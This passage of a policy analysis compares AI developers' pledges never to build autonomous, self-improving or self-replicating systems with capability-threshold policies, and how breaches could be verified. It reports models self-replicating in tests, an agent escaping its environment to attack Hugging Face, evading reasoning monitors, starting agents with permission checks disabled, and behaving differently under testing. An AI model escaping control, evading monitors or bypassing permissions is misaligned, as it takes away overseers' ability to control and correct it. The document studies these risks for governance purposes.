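The companies' lists of risks differ enough to change whether a model crosses a threshold. Astra reached OpenAI's highest level because of its hacking ability, but Anthropic's RSP has no threshold for cyberattacks. An Anthropic model with equal hacking ability would not cross an RSP threshold on that ground alone, although the company has other policies that deal with misuse.

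METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies eight company policies with conditions for halting development, including those of all four companies discussed here. The conditions vary widely. Microsoft's is the plainest: "we will pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices catch up with the risk. It takes effect only after Microsoft concludes that its own mitigations are not enough.

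Anthropic's promise to delay depends on its competitors and applies to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can contain the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. If a rival is close behind and its safety measures are poor or unknown, Anthropic has promised no delay, although it says it would "strongly consider" one. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in this last case, which is arguably also the most likely.

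### Microsoft uses both forms at once

Microsoft's framework covers the frontier models the company develops itself, so it applies to Microsoft AI, the division whose head says it will never build certain systems. The division is therefore subject to both kinds of red line, and both address autonomy.

In the framework, Microsoft measures autonomy mainly by how much human work a model can do alone. A model rated medium can do software tasks that would take a person a few hours, but needs help with complex errors. One rated high can do several days' worth of general work and correct such errors itself, or do most coding as well as an expert. One rated critical can "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline" at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Microsoft requires further review and mitigations before deploying a model rated high or critical, but doesn't ban either.

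Suleyman's pledge to refuse high or total autonomy has no scale and no mitigation clause. A model that could do all of Microsoft's AI research but had to wait for a person to approve each new experiment would rate critical under the framework, because the rating depends on what the model can do. It might not breach the pledge, because people would still be directing it.

Read literally, Microsoft's framework could even be the stricter of the two. Microsoft promises to re-evaluate a model after mitigation "to ensure capabilities are rated low or medium". This makes sense for weapons, where refusals reduce the help a user gets. But AI agents are meant to work for days without supervision, and the only way to bring that ability down to medium is to make the agent worse. Elsewhere Microsoft refers to keeping the *risk level* at low or medium, which would allow it to release a very capable agent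 with good monitoring. This second reading seems more likely, since Microsoft sells agents.

The closest match is on loss of control. Microsoft defines this as a model's ability to undermine human control until nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut it down, which nearly describes the system that Suleyman says he will not create. Microsoft added loss of control to its list of tracked capabilities in February 2026 but has set no levels for it, and says it is still researching how to evaluate the risk before deployment and how much of it to accept. Microsoft AI's pledge is useful here because it applies even while no threshold exists, but without a test the company might not notice that it had broken the pledge.

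The framework's pause clause also turns Suleyman's December 2025 promise to halt work on a runaway system into company policy. If Microsoft finds such a risk and cannot sufficiently mitigate it, the company must stop development, and executives in named roles decide on deployment.

### Karnofsky's argument for if-then rules

Holden Karnofsky, who later worked on the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's RSP, made the best-known case for thresholds in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment is the same as a threshold promise, including the delay if the safeguards are not ready.

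Karnofsky's main argument is that people can accept a capability threshold without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. One board member might expect AI to help novices build biological weapons within a year, while another thinks it will take decades. The two will never agree to stop training today, but they may well agree that a model with that ability needs strong protection against misuse and theft. The sceptic expects the rule to impose no burden for a long time, and the worried member gets it written down before it is needed. The rule also gives engineers a list of things to start building.

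A sceptic has more reason to object to a design refusal than to an if-then rule. Someone who thinks self-improving AI is far away might still promise never to build it, since they would expect to give up little. But someone who thinks such AI could be made safe has a reason to refuse, because the promise would bind the company even after the safety problem was solved. An if-then rule would allow the company to build the system once the safeguards exist.

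However, the agreement works only if both board members accept that the ability is dangerous, that a particular test can detect it, and that the listed safeguards would be enough. These questions can seem like details while the threshold is far off. Once a model gets close, the answers determine whether a product ships, and people who disagreed about timing may also disagree about evidence. METR and Anthropic agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but disagreed about whether those models might have crossed a threshold.

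A rule that is easy to sign may also be hard to keep, because a sceptic who agreed to it when a pause seemed remote may not accept the pause when it is required. When Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause, Karnofsky expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments".

### The objection that thresholds lead to the edge

Critics object that a threshold policy permits everything short of the threshold. A developer can keep its promise and still train more capable models until one is just below the threshold, and with safeguards it can go further. If the tests underrate that model, or the next one improves faster than expected, the developer crosses the threshold before deciding how to respond. A company that had refused to build that whole class of system would have stopped much earlier, provided it recognised the class in time.

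Defenders reply that the developer is supposed to set the threshold below the point of real danger, test often enough to catch a model before it reaches that point, and act as if the threshold has been crossed when in doubt, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. They add that stopping much earlier also has drawbacks. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong mitigations, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

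The first part of this reply depends on the size of the margin, and the evidence on that is not very reassuring. Anthropic gave up its numerical margin because it could not calculate one with confidence. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking, and Astra went past that to Critical. OpenAI learned this from tests in time to protect the public release, but only after it had trained a model with the ability.

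That order of events is tolerable when the main danger comes from outside users, because the developer can keep them away from the model while it builds the safeguards. It's much less tolerable when the danger is the model's own behaviour inside the company, or its use to speed up research on the next model. In those cases the risk begins with internal use, so a safeguard added just before release comes late. Amodei seems to accept part of this. He now wants legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which would restrict how fast developers approach a threshold as well as what they must do when they reach it.

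## What exactly each form forbids

A pledge against self-improving AI and a threshold for it can cover quite different systems, depending on a few words. The most important word in a pledge is usually "designed" or a similar word. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* uses "designed", and Microsoft AI's draft code uses "engineered", according to Claims Journal.

### Four readings of "designed to"

A company that says it did not design a system to do something could mean any of four things:

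- Aim: the developer did not want the system to have the property.
- Permissions: the developer did not give the system the tools and access it would need.
- Knowledge: the developer did not know that the system had the property.
- Foresight: the developer could not reasonably have expected it.

American criminal law grades guilt in a similar way. The Model Penal Code, a template for state laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, distinguishes acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. The permissions reading has no counterpart among these four, because it concerns what the company did, not what anyone had in mind.

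Suppose a company that has pledged never to design systems that are highly autonomous, improve themselves or copy themselves builds a coding agent. The product brief specifies an agent that can maintain a customer's software for a week without supervision. It doesn't mention AI research or copying. Once the agent works, the company's own researchers connect it to the training cluster and let it start training runs for its successor, because waiting for approvals was slowing them down. They give it no access to its own weights. Shortly before release, testers put a copy of the weights in a sealed environment and find that the agent can install and start itself on a second machine when told to.

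| Reading | High autonomy | Self-improvement | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | breaks the pledge | keeps it | keeps it |
| Permissions | breaks it | breaks it | keeps it |
| Knowledge | breaks it | breaks it | breaks it once the testers report |
| Foresight | breaks it | breaks it | breaks it even without a test, if earlier models came close |

The company and its critics would dispute different entries. The researchers wanted faster experiments, so the company can say that nobody aimed at self-improvement. A critic would answer that letting an agent train its successor is self-improvement, whatever the reason.

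A pledge never to build an AI system that can replicate itself is the hardest to interpret. If it forbids only knowingly building such a system, a company can keep the pledge by never testing for the ability, which gives it a reason not to test. If it instead forbids building any system that a competent developer would have expected to have the ability, avoiding the test no longer helps, but someone has to judge what such a developer would have expected. That is difficult because competent developers are often surprised by what their systems can do.

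The declaration's phrase "designed so that they can" is ambiguous because "so that" can introduce a purpose or a result. If it introduces a result, the clause is close to a ban on the ability itself.

### Abilities nobody asked for

The main weakness of banning systems by what they are designed to do is that models also gain abilities nobody planned, and self-replication is the clearest example. To copy itself to another computer, a model has to rent a server, move large files, install software and work out why a program won't start. These are ordinary software engineering skills, and a developer who trains a good coding agent will train it in all of them. A pledge that forbids only systems meant to self-replicate therefore rules out very little that a commercial developer would want to build.

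In an early demonstration, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether two openly available models could each produce a separate, running copy of themselves without human help (*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, 2024). Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. In a 2025 follow-up, the group tested 32 AI systems and reported that 11 could copy themselves, including one small enough to run on a personal computer.

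These tests were easier than the word "self-replication" suggests. The systems already had access to their own weights, they were following the researchers' instructions, and nobody was trying to stop them. They did not have to get the copy onto someone else's computer or pay for one. The studies are good evidence that ordinary models can carry out the technical step of copying, but weak evidence that a model could spread and survive on its own.

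The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined the harder parts of self-replication separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering how a model might obtain money and computing power, get hold of its weights, install itself elsewhere and keep running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine families when given the hardest versions of the tasks. Models handled cloud computing providers well but struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Because they tested the steps one at a time, the scores don't show whether a model could carry out the whole sequence.

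Later that year the institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are best treated as a minimum. In 2026 agents also got out of test environments. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the OpenAI model responsible for the Hugging Face attack because the company had underestimated what it could do.

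Even a ban on the ability itself would leave room for dispute over whether it covered the Fudan cases. The IDAIS scientists' red line covers copying without human "approval and assistance". The Fudan researchers gave approval by telling the systems to copy themselves, but they did not assist.

### A treaty that bans a design

Governments faced a similar drafting problem with lasers. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, adopted a protocol on blinding laser weapons. It prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It does not cover blinding as an "incidental or collateral effect" of the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment.

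The ban was worded this way for a practical reason. Armed forces use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some of these can damage eyes. A ban on every laser able to blind would have outlawed equipment that no major military would give up. Similarly, a ban on every AI system able to cause a particular harm could outlaw coding agents that developers would not give up.

The protocol on blinding lasers is tighter than most AI pledges in two respects. It defines permanent blindness as irreversible loss of sight, with visual acuity below 20/200 using both eyes. It also covers lasers outside the ban, requiring states to take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people with them. A company that copied this structure would refuse to design self-replicating systems and would also promise precautions for any system that turned out to be able to replicate, and that second promise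 is more or less a capability threshold.

The comparison with lasers breaks down because a model's purpose is harder to identify. An inspector can learn a good deal about a laser's purpose from its power, wavelength and sights, but a model uses the same weights to repair a customer's database and to copy itself, and nothing in the weights shows which use the developer intended.

### Pledging permissions and architecture

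Defenders of pledges reasonably reply that although a developer may be unable to predict what a model will learn, it chooses the model's tools, permissions and architecture. For instance, it decides whether a system updates its own weights while people are using it.

A pledge in these terms might read: "No AI system will start a training run for its successor until a named employee has approved that run." The developer of the coding agent would have broken this pledge on the day the researchers connected the agent to the cluster, and access records would prove it. Nobody would need to ask what the company intended or how capable the agent was. All three properties allow wording of this kind:

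- For autonomy, a limit on how long an agent may run, or how much it may spend, before a person has to renew its permission.
- For recursive self-improvement, human approval of each training run and each change to a model's weights.
- For self-replication, no access to the model's own weights, and no authority to rent computers.

This is the strongest version of a design refusal, but it has limits. Permissions are decided for a system that already exists, so the developer is promising never to connect such a system, rather than never to build one. The developer also loses control of permissions once other people have the weights. Anyone who downloaded the two models in the first Fudan study could connect them to whatever they liked, and a thief could do the same with a stolen model. An agent can also break out of its environment and gain access that nobody gave it, as happened to OpenAI.

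Separate teams in an organisation can also gradually give an agent everything it needs to copy itself, even if no single team does. For example, one team might let the agent read its weights while another lets it rent servers. A pledge has to cover the combination of permissions, and somebody has to keep track of it.

### How developers word their thresholds

Threshold policies avoid the problem of intent because they depend on what a model can do or how much it has sped up research. Developers have still put far more work into defining self-improvement than the other two properties.

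| Company | Autonomy | Recursive self-improvement | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | under study, with provisional levels | a generation of progress in one fifth of the 2024 time, or a superhuman research agent | under study |
| Anthropic | sabotage by a model with wide access to sensitive assets | two years of progress in one year, or a model that can replace the research staff | had a threshold from 2023 to 2024 |
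| Google DeepMind | enough stealth to threaten human control | substantially faster progress, or full automation of any research team | had a threshold from 2024 to 2025 |
| Microsoft | hours or days of human work done alone | full automation of AI research at a fraction of the cost | none |

#### Recursive self-improvement

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. It meets this test if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it causes a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustainably for several months. This is the most specific number any developer gives. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks, which implies that the step originally took about 20 weeks.

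The 20-week figure is hard to get from the public dates. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025. The step from o1 to o3 therefore took 14 weeks if measured to the announcement or 31 weeks if measured to the release, and one fifth of that is just under three weeks or just over six. A model that produced the next generation in four weeks, as in OpenAI's example, would cross the threshold if the step is measured to o3's release, but not if it is measured to the announcement.

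*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects more broadly that the company does not define a generational improvement, give a way to compare one release with another, or specify how long "several months" is. The paper proposes instead a halt once a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. This threshold would be much easier to apply, but it would measure something slightly different, since a model might finish two-month software projects and still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running.

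OpenAI's lower level, High, has no numerical threshold. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI has still applied this standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's November finding that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High, the first model it released to do so, and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had not.

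OpenAI may soon change these definitions. It said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because the document no longer fits the systems it is building, as Constantin reported. The November assessment still used the High level. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement more loosely, as AI development "itself accelerated by AI", and reports early signs of it in today's systems. Self-improvement has therefore already begun by that definition, although the company's newest model does not meet the framework's. OpenAI has asked for national rules that include shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, which would help.

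Anthropic used to have two thresholds for AI research. The lower was a model that could do all the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". As GovAI explained, the company replaced both in February 2026 with a single threshold, a model that could compress "two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers asked whether this meant doubling the progress of AI or doubling the output of researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in "aggregate AI capabilities". The two can differ greatly, because researchers who write code twice as fast may not produce better models twice as fast if their experiments have to wait for computing power.

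If AI tripled the pace of progress for a year, it would cross Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling, but not OpenAI's numerical threshold, which is a factor of five. The companies also use different baselines, the 2018 to 2024 average for Anthropic and 2024 alone for OpenAI. Both would have to work out how much of the speed-up came from AI and how much from extra staff and computing power, and without an agreed way to count this, the thresholds are less exact than they look.

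The other two companies use no number for the speed-up. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind had one threshold for AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and another for a model that could "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Readers have to guess how much acceleration is substantial and which years set the historical rate. Microsoft's critical level requires a model to be "majorly accelerating" AI research. Microsoft says it chose qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while understanding of frontier risk is still developing.

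#### Autonomy

Microsoft has the clearest wording on autonomy because it measures tasks by the hours or days they take a person. Testers can time people on a task and then see whether a model finishes it. The criteria for a high rating are less precise, since a model can also qualify by doing "the vast majority of coding tasks" as well as an expert.

OpenAI treats long-range autonomy as a research category, which means it studies the ability but has set no level that would stop a release. Its May 2026 framework has three tiers for loss of control, which describe autonomy and deception together. The top tier is for a model that outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and evades human control in ways that monitoring cannot reliably detect. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, and it decides whether a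 model has reached one by "holistic judgment".

A model belongs in the middle tier if it has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading such monitors "in some tests". Two informed people could accept that finding and still disagree about whether the model evades detection reliably enough to meet the second condition.

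Anthropic and Google DeepMind address autonomy in terms of the harm it might cause. GovAI describes Anthropic's sabotage category as the risk that a model with extensive access manipulates how the company trains or deploys later systems. Because this definition includes access, whether a model meets it depends partly on the permissions the company grants. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 wording, a model met the threshold if it had enough situational awareness and stealth that the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

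A threshold for high autonomy could be based on task length or on sabotage, and Microsoft AI's pledge could mean either. An obedient agent that works for a month would count as highly autonomous under the first but might not count at all under the second.

#### Self-replication

Thresholds for self-replication have mostly disappeared. Anthropic's 2023 policy had one, but in October 2024 the company replaced it with a checkpoint based on software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had a level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The company dropped that level in the next version, in February 2025.

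OpenAI keeps autonomous replication as a research category and defines it narrowly. The model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources "and commit illegal activities" that together cause severe harm, all without using abilities that OpenAI tracks in other categories. Read literally, the definition excludes a model that earns money legally and rents servers for its copies. It also excludes one that spreads by advanced hacking, because hacking has its own category. OpenAI plans to start tracking autonomous replication formally if the danger becomes clear enough.

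Companies had a reason to drop these thresholds. Self-replication is dangerous mainly in combination with something else, such as hacking or sabotage, and testing the combination may measure the risk better. But none of the four companies now has a binding threshold for self-replication itself, so the pledges and declarations are the only red lines against it, however loosely they define it.

### Rules and standards

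*Rules Versus Standards* (Louis Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes legal rules from standards by when someone decides what they require. Legislators decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves much of that decision to a judge afterwards. Rules are harder to write, but standards are harder to obey and apply because everyone has to work out what a standard requires in each case.

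"We will never build an unbounded system" works as a standard, despite being worded like a rule, because someone has to decide later what counts as unbounded. The same is true of "designed to" until a company says which reading it means. OpenAI's one-fifth test, Anthropic's doubling and Microsoft's hours and days are closer to rules, but terms like "substantially", "majorly" and "holistic judgment" move a threshold back towards a standard. For self-improvement and autonomy, the thresholds companies have written are more precise in advance than the pledges, though less precise than their numbers make them look.

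Kaplow argued that rules are worth the effort of drafting when the same situation comes up often, and that standards suit rare and varied cases. By that test, a standard is defensible for deciding whether a new model can automate research, since the question arises only a few times a year and looks different each time. Engineers make decisions about permissions every day, so a company can write rules for them. One such rule, which requires a named employee to approve each training run, is a design refusal and the most precise red line of either form.

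Standards can also become more precise with use, as courts decide cases and later courts follow them. Thresholds can become more precise in a similar way when developers publish their assessments. OpenAI's phrase about a mid-career assistant is a little clearer now that outsiders know GPT-6.2 Astra qualifies and GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't. A pledge gets clearer this way only if the company publishes the projects it turned down.

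## How anyone would know the line had been crossed

To show that a developer has crossed a capability threshold, an outsider needs access to the model, a suitable test and a judgement about what the score means. An outsider trying to show that a developer broke a pledge never to build a certain kind of system needs to know what the company was trying to build and how it built it, and testing the finished model reveals little about either.

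### Evidence of ability and evidence of purpose

Which records would prove a breach of a pledge depends on how "designed to" is interpreted. If the pledge concerns what the developer wanted, the best evidence is research plans and requests for computing power. If it concerns permissions, an investigator needs access settings and logs. If it concerns what the developer knew or should have expected, the investigator needs dated test reports, including those for earlier models.

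| Evidence | What it can show | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Research plans and budget requests | what the developer wanted | the developer |
| Training objectives | what behaviour the training rewarded | the developer |
| Permission settings | what staff allowed the system to do | the developer |
| Activity logs | what the system did | the developer |
| Dated test reports | what the developer knew, and when | the developer and any outside testers |
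| Capability scores | what the model can do | the developer, outside testers and, after release, anyone who tests it |

Even an investigator with full access might find the records ambiguous. If a training objective rewards an agent for finishing week-long software projects, the company could be building a product for customers or a replacement for its own researchers. Staff who know about the pledge may also choose their words carefully, and the investigator can't easily tell whether the company has handed over every project's records.

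Permissions leave the clearest records, but a settings file shows only what staff meant to allow. An auditor who read only the settings would miss cases where a model got around them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around broken permission checks. In very rare cases, it started further agents with the checks switched off. Such incidents made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, though that could still mean dozens per million.

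With both pledges and capability thresholds, it is easier to prove that a line has been crossed than that it hasn't. One research brief proposing a self-improving system would be strong evidence that a company had broken a pledge not to build one, but a thousand briefs without such a proposal would not prove that it had kept the pledge. Similarly, completing a task shows that a model is capable of it, but a failed attempt might have succeeded with a better prompt.

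Once a model is on sale, any competent tester may be able to show that it has crossed a capability threshold, unless the safeguards on the public version hide the ability. Proof that a developer has broken a pledge never to build a certain system will more likely come from an employee, a leak or a court order.

### Chance error and weak elicitation

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 50% success on a certain kind of task, and its model would succeed on 60% of such tasks if testers drew out its full ability. The model is over the threshold, but testers can try only a sample of tasks, and the model may score below 50% on that sample by chance.

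If the threshold is a 50% score and the model has an independent 60% chance of completing each task, it has about a 13% chance of completing nine or fewer tasks on a 20-task test. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold. With 100 tasks, the chance of this error, which would require the model to complete 49 or fewer, falls to less than 2%.

Suppose the testers write poor prompts or leave out a tool the model needs, so that it succeeds on only 45% of the tasks. The true rate is still 60%, and someone with better prompts could reach it. The probability of a false pass is then about 59% with 20 tasks, and it rises to about 82% with 100 tasks because the larger test measures the 45% rate more precisely.

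| Number of tasks | False pass with full elicitation (60% success) | False pass with weak elicitation (45% success) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 59% |
| 100 | under 2% | 82% |
| 1,000 | almost never | over 99.9% |

More tasks therefore reduce chance error but don't correct for weak elicitation. The developer can allow for weak elicitation by acting at a lower score. If it acts at 40% instead of 50%, the poorly prompted model would score below the threshold on a 100-task test only about 13% of the time. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms, since a model whose full ability is 45% would reach it about 87% of the time. The developer also has to guess how much lower to go, because nobody knows how much ability the testers missed until someone finds a better method.

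Microsoft's framework requires each screening benchmark to have enough prompts to allow for randomness in a model's answers. In the deeper assessment, testers must try to draw out the model's full ability and record their assumptions and any doubts about the method's validity. Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. This could lower a score just as failing to draw out their full ability does, and it could be harder to notice.

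### When the tests stop working

A test becomes *saturated* when the best models score so high on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. Microsoft tries to avoid this by screening with benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%.

Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 could run online influence campaigns. A version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and measured success against simulated people. That is a defensible reading of a weak test, but it means that a model reached the score linked to a threshold without the company concluding that it had crossed the threshold.

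Outside evaluators have run into the same difficulty. In June 2026, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on the abilities of the earlier model Mythos 5. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. METR could not establish a limit, and said that doing so by testing alone would require more hard tasks. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

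When evaluators can't test enough, they rely more on what developers tell them. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on background information and material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, supplemented by a few tests of its own. Later that month, METR (2026) said its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. In November, METR (2026) was "uncertain" whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely. METR had much greater access for a separate assessment of research at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

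Thresholds for AI research are especially hard to check from outside because they concern how a model affects a company's internal work. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the company's threshold, saying the model was "not close to substituting for" its own research scientists and engineers. An outsider can test a model's coding but needs to see the work inside the company to check that claim, so the evidence is nearly as private as evidence of whether a pledge has been kept.

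Judgements about weapons have also become less certain. In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

A score may not show whether a model has crossed a threshold, as the evidence on Mythos 5.2 illustrates. In an exercise involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed their task within 16 hours without the model. Yet graders have never given any report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and agrees that the model was below the higher threshold, but complains that such decisions are "ultimately a function of vibes". Mowshowitz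 wanted Anthropic to say what higher number would have triggered the threshold. This is a fair request, because without such a number, an outsider with all the results still cannot tell whether Anthropic applied its threshold correctly.

OpenAI's experience with Astra was different because the decisive evidence was that the model succeeded, producing working attacks on a browser and an operating system. By OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. People could argue about what counts as "many" or "hardened", but the attacks made the finding that Astra had reached Critical much easier to defend than OpenAI's earlier statement that it could not rule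 the level out.

### A numerical limit disputed for years

Even when a threshold is an exact number, people can disagree about whether someone has crossed it. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both countries said they were observing the limit from 1976, but the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. For most of that period, American officials suspected or accused the Soviet Union of breaking it.

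Neither side could measure the other's bombs directly. Analysts recorded the seismic waves from an explosion, calculated a magnitude *m*, and converted it into a yield *Y* in kilotons with a formula based on past explosions of known yield. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give one published formula for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and another for the American site in Nevada:

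- Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*
- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

If a test registers a magnitude of 6.0, the Semipalatinsk formula gives a log₁₀ *Y* of (6.0 − 4.45) / 0.75, or about 2.07, so the yield is 117 kilotons and the test is legal. The Nevada formula gives about 2.57, so the yield is 370 kilotons, more than twice the limit. The formulas differ because hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so a bomb of a given size produces a smaller signal there.

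American analysts had built their original formula from tests in Nevada and the Sahara, and had no Soviet explosion of known yield to correct it against. They had good reason to expect errors, because the Nevada-based formula had given 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993).

In 1977 a US Air Force review panel agreed that Soviet readings needed a correction, but recommended only about half the amount that the seismic data suggested, so as not to underestimate Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the official correction at 0.2 units of magnitude and argued for 0.45 at Semipalatinsk. The US government kept its own formula secret, but the published Nevada formula shows how much the choice matters:

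| How an analyst converts a Soviet reading of 6.0 | Yield | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada formula, no correction | 370 kilotons | no |
| Nevada formula, official correction of 0.2 | 209 kilotons | no |
| Nevada formula, correction of 0.45 from Evernden and Marsh | 103 kilotons | yes |
| Semipalatinsk formula | 117 kilotons | yes |

The correction became a political issue. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a 1984 paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, complained that the Carter administration had used it to reclassify apparent violations of around 300 kilotons as compliant. But the scientific case for a large correction was stronger. Evernden and Marsh estimated it at about 0.45 by two separate methods, one of which used surface waves, which the rock under Nevada does not weaken in the same way.

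The estimates also had random error. American officials said they were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining three independent methods would have cut the factor to about 1.5, just as adding tasks reduces chance error in an AI evaluation. But combining methods could not replace calibration against explosions of known yield. The treaty provided for the two countries to exchange calibration data once both had ratified it. The United States delayed ratification, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, so the exchange did not happen until June 1988.

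That year the two countries also measured test explosions together. The on-site method that American officials preferred gave 155 to 163 kilotons for an American test in Nevada, slightly over the limit. Soviet seismic stations measured the same test at 140 kilotons. The United States insisted that the test was legal, which was plausible because the excess was within the on-site method's margin of error. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, these joint experiments led to the treaty's ratification on 11 December 1990.

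AI evaluators have no direct equivalent of an explosion of known yield. The nearest substitute would be to compare models' test scores with how much the models actually sped up research or helped people in realistic trials. Developers hold most of the information about research speed, so they would have to share it, as the two governments eventually did. Even then, "substantially accelerated" research may lack a measure as definite as a nuclear explosion's yield.

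### Who has to prove what

The nuclear dispute was also about the burden of proof. In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as his reason for saying "it is likely the Soviets are violating the treaty". Someone who required the accuser to prove a violation would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same readings.

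A threshold policy can require safeguards only after tests show that a model has crossed the line, or whenever the developer cannot rule a crossing out. The second rule is stricter because the developer must act even while the evidence is unclear. Anthropic followed it when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, as did OpenAI with Astra in August 2026. Anthropic seems to have been less strict about the higher weapons threshold in September, when it was still uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed it but released the public version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Its doubts may have been smaller in that case. Stating how much doubt is acceptable would let readers judge.

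Microsoft's framework requires staff who want to deploy a model to make a case that they have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards will allow secure deployment. Executives then decide, and must also judge whether staff made "a good faith attempt" to find out what the model can do. Since both groups work for Microsoft, the public still has to trust the company's account.

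Published pledges never to build certain systems usually don't require the developer to show that it is complying. Work continues until a critic proves a breach, which requires records that only the company holds. A company could take on the burden of proof itself by requiring every research brief to explain why the proposed system will not have the forbidden property.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in a statement published by US senator Chuck Schumer that the law should require developers to give regulators rigorous evidence of safety. He thinks words like "safety" and "harm" are too vague for regulation, but that regulators could name certain plainly unacceptable behaviours as red lines. *Affirmative safety*, a 2024 paper, points out that mature high-risk industries already put the burden of proof on the developer or manufacturer.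 An article published by the OECD compares red lines on AI behaviour to the safeguards that prevent nuclear meltdowns, and says developers should have to show "with high confidence" that their systems will comply.

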